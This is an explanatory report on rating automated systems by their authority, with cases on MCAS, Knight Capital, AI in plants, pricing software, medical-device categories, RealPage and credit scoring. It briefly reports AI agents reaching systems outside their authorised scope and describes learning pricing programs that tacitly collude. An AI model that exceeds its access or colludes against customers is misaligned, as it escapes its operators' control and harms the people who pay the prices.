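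### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Both standards require a judgement about whether people will react in time. Boeing had to make a similar judgement about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on its 737 MAX airliner. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the aircraft's new, larger engines made it aerodynamically unstable in critical situations. Its nose tended to pitch up when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was already high.

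MCAS was a simple correction for this. Slides from SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute, describe it as a modification of an existing system for trimming the aircraft. It activated under conditions that a programmer could write as a few if-statements: the pilots were flying manually, the flaps were fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with the Mach number. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down until the angle fell below the threshold.

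During development, Boeing gave MCAS more control over the aircraft's stabiliser and extended its use to more situations. The official Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), covers the system's design and certification as well as the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes the report's finding that Boeing raised the limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, much more than the original safety assessment had specified. AirInsight quotes a related conclusion that Boeing had also extended the function to low Mach numbers.

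Boeing's hazard analysis rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" on the scale used in civil aviation. This rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. AirlineRatings reported that Boeing did not use a flight simulator to test either the full 2.5 degrees of movement at low speed or repeated activations. If the function can activate repeatedly, the total movement can exceed the limit on a single activation.

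The rating also relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. According to Malaysiakini, the crew of the Lion Air flight that crashed took about eight seconds, as did the crew who had met the same problem the previous evening. The pilots had little chance to prepare, because their manuals did not mention MCAS. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had rejected the idea of an indicator light for it.

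Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 after a faulty angle-of-attack reading repeatedly triggered MCAS. All 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet, as The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash* recounts. The Indonesian investigators blamed Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida component supplier, but they also concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design and a redundant system.

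The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied both accidents in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In a summary, the NTSB noted that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions behind the hazard analysis. Federal guidance allowed such assumptions without clearly directing manufacturers to consider the effect of several simultaneous alerts. A pilot who responds promptly to one known fault in a simulator may take much longer to find the same fault among several alarms.

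Under the military matrix, the change to MCAS would have altered its rating only if the analyst had reconsidered severity. Suppose an analyst had put the original MCAS in category 2, because the pilots had time to intervene, and had judged its worst accident to be marginal, giving an index of 3. Raising the limit to 2.5 degrees would not by itself change the category, which depends on whether anyone can intervene, not on how far the stabiliser moves. An analyst who checked only that pilots could still override the function would therefore have left the index at 3. If the greater movement made the worst accident catastrophic, the index would become 1, and Boeing would have had to analyse the design and the code.

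A system needs a new rating when its authority changes, such as when it gains a larger range of movement or a wider set of operating conditions, or when an override is removed, even if most of the code stays the same. The Department of Defense standard covers part of this explicitly. Under it, engineers should reconsider the control categories when they connect older software to a larger group of systems, and look for new hazards when interfaces, users, hardware or software change. If they find that a risk is higher than they had thought, the responsible authority must formally accept it again.

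Designers can also reduce a system's authority. The FAA (2021), the US aviation regulator, identified aspects of the design that Boeing had to address before the aircraft could return to service. The revised MCAS compares readings from two sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. These changes limit MCAS's authority without relying on better predictions of how quickly a startled crew will react.

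### AI in plants and power grids

Factories, power grids and waterworks run on *operational technology*, the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on adding AI to these systems. Seven other agencies from six countries contributed. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but operators may also apply it to simpler automation.

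The agencies do not score systems. They recommend limits on particular kinds of access:

| Access | Recommended limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Active control of equipment | Limit it unless a person is in the loop | Faults could endanger people, and the AI may respond too slowly for the process |
| Permanent inbound connections | Push data out of the plant's network instead | Intruders could use the AI system as a lasting route into the plant |
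| Safety decisions by language models | Avoid them | The models may invent plausible but false information |
| New remote connections | Approve them and route them through existing protected gateways | Each connection gives attackers another possible way in |
| Operational data | Control who can view, change or store it | Attackers could use it to plan a more precise attack |

The limits on connections guard against deliberate attacks, which the military standard's definition of an accident leaves out because it covers only unintentional harm. Anyone who takes over a program gains its control authority. Even a harmless maintenance tool can be dangerous if its link to the supplier's servers lets an intruder reach the controllers. The agencies therefore prefer one-way transfers, in which the plant sends out the data the tool needs and the tool has no standing access to the plant.

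Read-only access can also be dangerous. An attacker could use diagrams of the plant and records of its normal pressures to choose which valve to target. A read-only tool can also cause damage through bad advice. In a fictional example, CISA and ASD's ACSC describe an AI system that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. The only risk they list is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, and the system could miss one without having permission to control anything.

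Human supervision also has limits when AI controls equipment directly, and the agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person must step in. They also recommend keeping conventional automation or manual control available, and switching to it when the AI's performance falls below a set level.

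This fallback works only if operators keep their manual skills, so the agencies recommend regular training, in which operators also practise checking the AI's output against other sensors and what they can see and hear themselves. A plant with the same backup controls would be less safe if it let this training lapse, but a list of the AI system's permissions would not show the difference.

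## Digital permissions and access to money

Many programs act on the world without controlling machinery, because other computers accept their instructions. A payroll program pays salaries when the bank accepts its payment file, and a trading program buys shares when an exchange accepts its orders. To rate such a program by its access, an assessor has to list its permissions, much as an engineer lists the valves and motors a controller can move.

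### What a program may read, write, spend and trigger

A hypothetical program reorders stock for a chain of hardware shops by reading the sales records and adding lines to a purchase file. It has no access to a bank account and cannot contact a supplier. But at midnight a purchasing program sends every line in the file to a supplier as a binding order, and an accounts program pays the bill when the goods arrive.

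| | The program's own permissions | After following the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Sales and stock records | The same |
| Write | The purchase file | The purchase file, order records and payment records |
| Spend | Nothing | Whatever the orders cost |
| Trigger | Nothing | Orders, deliveries and bank payments |

If a reorder program writes an order for 10,000 hammers instead of 100 to a queue, and another program executes the queue without checking it, the company buys 10,000 hammers. Permission to write to such a queue therefore amounts to permission to execute the orders in it.

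To find such chains, the assessor can draw an arrow from each program to every program that acts on its output, and then follow the arrows. Let D(q) be the permissions that program q holds itself, and let R(p) be program p together with every program that the arrows lead to from p. The effective access of p, written E(p), then satisfies

$$E(p) \subseteq \bigcup_{q \in R(p)} D(q)$$

E(p) is usually smaller than the set on the right, because one program can seldom make another use all of its permissions. The purchasing program may also be able to delete suppliers, but a line in the purchase file only makes it place an order. Checks along the chain reduce the access further. If the purchasing program rejects any order above $5,000, one wrong line can cost at most $5,000, although a thousand could still cost $5 million.

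*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a framework for AI agents that is also a useful checklist for simpler programs. It lists types of action such as making payments, publishing official messages, running code, editing files and changing system settings. The paper lists actions rather than tools because many tools do the same job and a single tool may allow many different actions. Even a program with permission only to read data can do damage. In one of the paper's examples, a program can overwhelm a database by repeating inefficient queries.

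Khoo and colleagues regard systems with more of these capabilities as inherently riskier, particularly if the capabilities have a significant impact. That impact matters more than the number of capabilities. For example, a program that can only pay invoices could empty an account, which would do more harm than a program that can copy, rename, sort and delete holiday photos.

In 2026, AI agents reached systems outside their authorised scope, so an agent can access at least what its permissions cover, and possibly more. The reorder program cannot search for new routes to other systems, but it may contain functions that its owner has forgotten. A list based on the program's normal activity would miss them.

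### Adding up the attack surface

Computer security researchers have tried to put numbers on lists like these. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing's attack-surface metric, which they set out in a 2011 paper, compares similar programs by the ways an attacker could use them. It covers the *methods* that outsiders can call, the *channels* through which they can connect, and the *data* through which they can pass information in or out. For each item, the analyst divides the damage an attacker could do by the effort needed to gain access, and then adds up the ratios:

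$$\left(\sum_{m \in \text{methods}} \frac{d_m}{e_m},\quad \sum_{c \in \text{channels}} \frac{d_c}{e_c},\quad \sum_{i \in \text{data}} \frac{d_i}{e_i}\right)$$

Here d is damage potential and e is effort. A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights an attacker must obtain before calling it.

Suppose an analyst assigns these scores to an online billing program:

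| Item | Type | Damage | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an invoice | Method | 2 | 1 (open to anyone) | 2 |
| Issue a refund | Method | 6 | 3 (needs a staff login) | 2 |
| Public web connection | Channel | 1 | 1 (open to anyone) | 1 |
| File of bank details | Data | 4 | 4 (needs an administrator) | 1 |

The attack surface is (4, 1, 1). If a developer removes the staff login from the refund function, the effort falls to 1 and the ratio rises to 6. The attack surface becomes (8, 1, 1), even though the refund code is the same.

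Manadhata and Wing used the metric to compare two open-source file-transfer programs. ProFTPD 1.2.10 had the smaller attack surface for methods, Wu-FTPD 2.6.2 had the smaller one for data, and the two were equal for channels. The metric does not combine the three totals, so neither program ranked better overall. An administrator would have to decide whether methods or data mattered more on a particular server.

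The totals can also be misleading. Ten trivial functions with a ratio of 1 each add up to more than the unprotected refund function, which has a ratio of 6. The damage score also depends on privileges, so the refund function would get the same score whether it could pay out $20 or $2 million.

Dividing by effort makes sense for attacks but not for accidents. The staff login cuts the refund function's score to a third, yet a logged-in employee could trigger a bug in it with one click. An assessor worried about accidents should use only the damage column.

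### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital Americas, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012, though nobody had attacked it. An order from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The fault was in SMARS, a program that routed share orders to exchanges. SMARS received "parent" orders from another part of Knight's system and split each into smaller "child" orders, depending on how many shares were available in each market. SMARS accounted for about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares.

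The servers that ran SMARS still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter in Power Peg stopped it from sending more child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The developers intended to delete Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work. As a result, the flag started the new function on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

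The exchange's program began on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

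In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

SMARS did all this with a permission it needed for its job. Before the accident, an assessor would have correctly listed "sends orders to exchanges". The list would have been more useful if it had included every function that programs could still call, whether or not anyone used it. Tracing the calls would then have shown that any program able to set the flag on an order could start Power Peg.

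Knight had several controls, but none of them stopped the orders:

| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| $2 million limit on the account that collected unmatched trades | Nothing connected the limit to the sending of orders |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | It relied on a person to watch it, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| Limit on the price of an order | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction |
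| Checks for erroneous orders | They came before SMARS, when the orders were still correct |

The SEC found that Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The staff had not asked what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not look for similar weaknesses in others.

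### Limits that apply before an order is sent

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. The market access rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
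- orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The financial limit is a cap on exposure, which here means the money the broker has at risk. In its simplest form, suppose X is the value of the broker's current positions and outstanding orders, and L is the limit. The control rejects a new order for q shares at price p if

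$$X + pq > L$$

*Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), by SEC staff, says the SEC's market access rule covers orders typed by a trader as well as those generated by a computer. The staff allow manual checks only if people handle the whole order by hand, for example by taking it over the phone, writing it on paper and trading it on the exchange floor. If any electronic system, however simple, helps to execute the order, the checks must be automatic.

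A working cap would have kept Knight's unwanted positions much smaller. They reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed the account's $2 million limit within about a second. A firm-wide limit would have to be much higher to allow normal trading, but at that rate even one of $500 million would have stopped the orders in less than four minutes.

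The rule does not specify a dollar amount. The broker chooses one, and SEC staff expect the broker to be able to show how the figure meaningfully limits its exposure. An assessor could use this figure when rating a trading program, just as they could use the range of movement of an aircraft's stabiliser. But the figure isn't a maximum loss. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and could have lost more or less depending on how prices moved. The formula also leaves out losses to other investors.

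A legal requirement does not ensure that the cap works either. The rule already applied to Knight at the time of the accident. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Pricing programs that learn to avoid competition

Caps can stop a program that trades far too much. They are less useful when every action is small and authorised, and the harm comes from how several programs respond to one another. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), using programs that could only set the price of one product.

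The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of how profitable each action a will be in each situation s, including the profits that follow later. After each action, it updates one entry:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')\right]$$

Here π is the profit it has just made and s′ is the situation it is now in. The learning rate α determines how much new experience counts, and the discount factor δ determines how much future profits count.

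In the main experiment, two simulated firms sold competing products. In each period, each firm's program chose one of 15 prices, and it stored only the two prices from the previous period. Each program's table therefore had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each of the 225 possible situations. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market. They chose prices at random at first, then gradually relied more on their tables. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and generally continued each session until neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods.

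They compared the average profit π̄ with the profit under ordinary competition, πᴺ, and the profit if both firms priced as a monopoly, πᴹ:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

If firms would each earn $100 by competing and $200 by acting as a monopoly, a profit of $185 each gives a Δ of 85%. Across the settings tested, Δ was between 70% and 90%.

Economists usually define collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps prices up, so high prices alone do not prove it. Two programs might charge high prices because they have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when one program cut its price. The cut brought a brief gain, but the other program retaliated with lower prices for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

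The programs behaved much more competitively when punishment could not work. Without memory of past prices, they could not respond to a cut, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. When the researchers reduced δ from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, Δ fell to 16%. Much of that 16% could be due to the limited choice of prices, since rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one gives a Δ of about 12%. Adding competitors also weakened collusion, but it remained substantial with three or four firms.

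A list of permissions would show that two programs can each set one price. The list would be the same whether the programs competed or colluded, and a fixed formula that adds 20% to cost would need the same permission. A price ceiling would limit the harm to customers, but whoever set it would need to know roughly what the competitive price was.

### Trading programs that hold back

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a similar effect in simulated financial markets. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how trading works, they studied speculators who have private information and use reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. The speculators learned to react too weakly to their information. When a trader with good news about a company buys many shares, the price quickly rises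 to reflect the news. By buying fewer, the speculators left more profit for one another, without agreeing to or communicating. Prices became less informative, and the market became less liquid, meaning it was harder for others to trade without moving the price.

The review describes two ways this can happen. In one, the speculators hold back because aggressive trading would provoke the others to trade aggressively too. This kind of collusion occurs only if prices are not too efficient and the informed traders' advantage is not too large.

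The other explanation, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji call "artificial stupidity", is that all the programs learn the same bias. For instance, a program might abandon a profitable strategy after an unlucky loss and try it too rarely to correct the mistake. If its competitors do the same, they all trade too cautiously. This can persist even in efficient markets.

Pre-trade limits would not catch either kind. Power Peg sent far too many orders, but these speculators place smaller orders than they would under competition, so they stay well within any cap on size or capital. Rating each program separately would also miss the problem. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that a market can work well even with naive traders, as long as their errors are independent. When many firms use similar learning programs, the errors may no longer cancel out.

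### Do the results apply to real markets?

The pricing programs were slow to settle, which is an obvious difficulty. At a typical setting they took an average of 850,000 periods, which is 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour and about 19 months for one that changes them every minute. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue, but they deliberately chose a slow method, and prices began to rise long before the programs had settled.

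Newer methods can learn much faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes a more modern method, able to choose any price in a range, that reached high prices after far less training. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, finds that programs using neural networks appear to learn to collude faster than those using ordinary Q-learning, although their final profits are lower.

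The simulated markets are also simpler than real ones. In some of the experiments covered by *Algorithmic collusion*, profits fell when the programs had more prices to choose from. Ordinary Q-learning treats $1.50 and $1.51 as unrelated options and learns about each separately, so a program that could generalise might do better. Changing demand is less of an obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), programs that could see demand rise and fall still kept profits above the competitive level, although those that gave great weight to future profits earned less than they did with constant demand.

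Researchers also disagree about whether the programs are colluding. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) describes research that attributes the high prices to unsophisticated programs that explore too little to find better strategies. *Algorithmic collusion* raises a related doubt about a price-setting experiment in which apparent punishments seemed immediately profitable. A program may therefore cut its price to win customers rather than to influence its rival's future behaviour.

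This dispute matters for how long high prices would last. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly drop programs that were very bad at maximising profit, so collusion by mistake should worry regulators less. But firms may not recognise a mistake that increases all their profits, and their customers pay too much in either case.

These simulations don't show how common the problem is. Calvano and colleagues note that firms rarely disclose details of their pricing software and that collusion is hard to detect from market data. Some programs only recommend a price for a person to accept. The experiments do establish that a program with very limited access and a small table of numbers can behave in ways nobody specified.

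An assessor can test the program for such conduct. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, the researchers artificially lower and raise a rival's price and record how the learning algorithm responds. The algorithm lowers its own price after a cut and generally raises it after an increase. A retailer could run the same test on a pricing program before connecting it to a shop, using copies of the program as its competitors.

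## Directness of impact: when a person stands between output and effect

A pricing program can change the prices on a shop's website by itself, or it can suggest prices for a manager to approve. Only the first version needs permission to edit the website, so a rating based on permissions would score the second lower. The lower score makes sense if the manager rejects the bad prices. If the manager approves every suggestion, the two versions have the same effect on customers.

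*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines directness of impact as the degree to which a system's actions affect the world "without mediation or intervention by a human". It is one of four characteristics the paper associates with agency in algorithms, along with underspecification, goal-directedness and long-term planning. The paper gives no scale for it, and the definition doesn't specify how much a person must do to count as intervening. A clerk who approves 400 of a program's decisions a day without reading them formally stands between output and effect, as does a doctor who examines a patient before accepting a program's diagnosis.

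### The medical-device matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, has turned a similar idea into categories. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that has a medical purpose but is not part of a hardware device, such as a phone app that analyses photographs of moles. It rates this software by the role its information plays and the patient's condition.

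The information can have one of three roles:

- *Treat or diagnose*: someone will use it to take an immediate or near-term action.
- *Drive clinical management*: it helps with treatment or diagnosis, or guides the next test or treatment.
- *Inform clinical management*: it will not trigger an immediate or near-term action.

A patient's situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if accuracy matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures, or if timely treatment matters for limiting irreversible harm. In a non-serious situation, accuracy is important but not critical. The two factors give a category from I, the lowest impact, to IV, the highest:

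| State of the patient | Treat or diagnose | Drive management | Inform management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The table follows a simple rule, although IMDRF does not write it as a formula. Let s be 3, 2 or 1 for a critical, serious or non-serious situation, and let r be 3, 2 or 1 for the three roles from left to right. Then

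$$\text{category} = \max(1,\; s + r - 2)$$

Moving the software one step away from the final decision therefore lowers its category as much as using it for a group of patients in less danger.

Suppose a company writes a program to measure the shape and growth of skin lesions. If doctors are meant to use it to decide whether a lesion is malignant, it diagnoses a possibly life-threatening disease, so s and r are both 3 and the program is in category IV. If it only supplements the other information a doctor uses to make the same diagnosis, r falls to 2 and the program is in category III, even though the measurements, the disease and the mistakes could all be identical. IMDRF gives examples of both kinds.

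The category depends on the manufacturer's description of the intended use, not on how doctors use the program. If a busy clinic accepts the "supplementary" result without looking closely at the lesion, the category III program has the effect of a category IV one. IMDRF lists the user's reliance on the output and ability to spot errors among the things that affect patient safety, but neither is a separate factor in the matrix.

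IMDRF partly accounts for directness through the patient's state. It expects a user in a serious but not critical situation to have time to notice a wrong recommendation. It also treats a serious situation as critical if untrained people use the software without a specialist's support. Even so, it puts a program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose in category II, because the program aids treatment that is not normally time-critical. A large overdose of insulin can kill, and a patient who trusts the program may inject whatever dose it shows.

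IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the matrix without replacing it. It covers a wider range of software, including programs inside hardware devices, and describes four degrees of autonomy:

| Degree of autonomy | How the output takes effect |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | It affects the next clinical action or decision without a user stepping in |
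| Conditionally autonomous | It does so only in some cases |
| Supervised | It takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can stop the device |
| Non-autonomous | A user considers it when making a decision |

IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy is a program that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. This leaves one kind of error unchecked. If the program classifies a scan with a tumour as normal, the clinician never sees the scan.

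The 2025 guidance also suggests questions for the assessor, such as whether the user has enough time to review the basis for an output and whether the user needs expertise to understand it. To estimate risk, IMDRF suggests setting the probability of a software failure to 1, as the US military handbook does, and then using other factors to estimate the chance of harm. The quality of human review is an obvious factor, but the guidance does not assign it a number.

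### What officials and doctors do with advice

The matrix assumes that a person between the software and the patient lowers the risk. That person can fail by accepting bad advice (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice. Studies of judges, doctors and social workers have found both errors.

A randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that helps judges decide whether to release people before trial. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes the set-up, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, gives the results for the sample of 1,891. Judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from the control group's.

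The tool's influence is the difference it makes to judges' decisions. This can be much smaller than the 70% rate of agreement, because judges might often have decided the same way without seeing the recommendation. In one laboratory study that *Man and machine* covers, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

Advice can also have its largest effect in a small group of cases. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a tool's recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges, who could share the blame with the tool. If so, a recommendation can change a decision without changing the judge's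 opinion of the defendant.

When judges do override a tool, they often make the decision worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examined bail decisions in a US city using data from October 2016 onward. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. The study covered 62 judges, according to *Man and machine*. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of reoffending or missing a court date, while the stronger ones paid more attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances.

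Selective overrides can also be unfair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how Kentucky introduced a risk tool to reform its bail system. Judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so racial disparities grew, and the tool did not increase releases overall. In Virginia, though, overrides prevented some harm, because a sentencing tool would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had followed it consistently.

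Whether an override helps depends partly on the quality of the advice. *Man and machine* describes a simulation in which a machine-learning model would have allowed courts either to cut crime by up to 24.7% or to jail up to 41.9% fewer people. In the Wisconsin experiment, the Public Safety Assessment would have made more mistakes on its own than judges did without it, so judges had less to lose by overriding it.

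How often doctors follow advice also varies. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts when prescribing medicines. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so doctors had learned to dismiss them. But in a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

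Risk depends on how often people follow wrong advice. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova were able to study this at a US child-welfare hotline because a software fault made its risk-scoring tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, so their review did catch some errors. By contrast, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. An overall agreement rate would not distinguish between these two groups of reviewers.

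### Policies that rely on human oversight

Many governments have made human oversight a condition for using algorithms. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents on the subject. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials have discretion to override an algorithm, and others require human input to be "meaningful". Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system.

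Green concludes that most research does not support human oversight policies, because people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. He also argues that oversight can make matters worse by giving agencies a false sense of security about flawed algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output, even if that official had little chance of noticing the mistake.

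*Man and machine* finds no evidence that judges rely on risk tools too much, and reports that in Virginia the influence of the recommendations declined over time. This contradicts Green less than it seems to, because judges who often ignore an algorithm do not show automation bias, but they are not correcting its errors either if their overrides are close to random. The high-quality studies also cover only a few tools, almost all in American courts, and a bail judge with professional independence may be more willing to disagree with a program than a junior benefits officer with a daily quota.

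Green proposes instead to move oversight to an earlier stage. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Under a risk rating that followed this approach, having a human reviewer would lower a system's score only if someone had tested the reviewer and the program together.

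### RealPage and the rent a landlord is free to reject

RealPage sells software that recommends rents for apartments. The landlord sets the rent, so the software can have a low rating for directness and no permission to change a lease. But in 2022, ProPublica reported estimates from former RealPage employees that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations. RealPage has said that the true figure for new leases is less than half.

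The US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave the company confidential data about their rents and leases, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. They also alleged that RealPage made its advice easier to accept than to reject. A landlord could switch on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically, while a property manager who wanted to charge a different rent had to give a reason.

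In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement that would end its case against RealPage without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. The software could no longer use competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent, though the company could still train its models on such data once it was at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions. The settlement would change the recommendations and the data used to make them, but landlords would remain as free to reject a recommendation as before.

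A settlement does not establish that the allegations were true or the size of any effect on rents. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied US landlords' use of rent-setting software and found pricing more consistent with coordination than with competition. They estimated from market data that this added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. This statistical estimate is not a court's finding about RealPage.

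The software could still cause harm even if the lower figure for acceptance is right. If a landlord rejects a recommended rent of $2,000 and charges $1,980, the decision is strictly an override. But if the landlord would otherwise have charged $1,900, the tenant still pays $80 of the $100 increase that the software recommended. An assessor should therefore measure how far decisions move towards the advice as well as how often they match it exactly.

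### When a score counts as the decision

In Europe, a similar question arose over credit scores. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

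The legal dispute turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA's scoring would fall outside the article. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered three conditions:

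1. There must be a decision. The CJEU interpreted this broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

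The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If only the bank's refusal counted, the person would lose protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty under the rules on automated decisions to explain its scoring and the bank generally doesn't have the information to explain it.

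Under the judgment, such scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract between the person and the company processing the data, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly consented to. An authorising law must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision.

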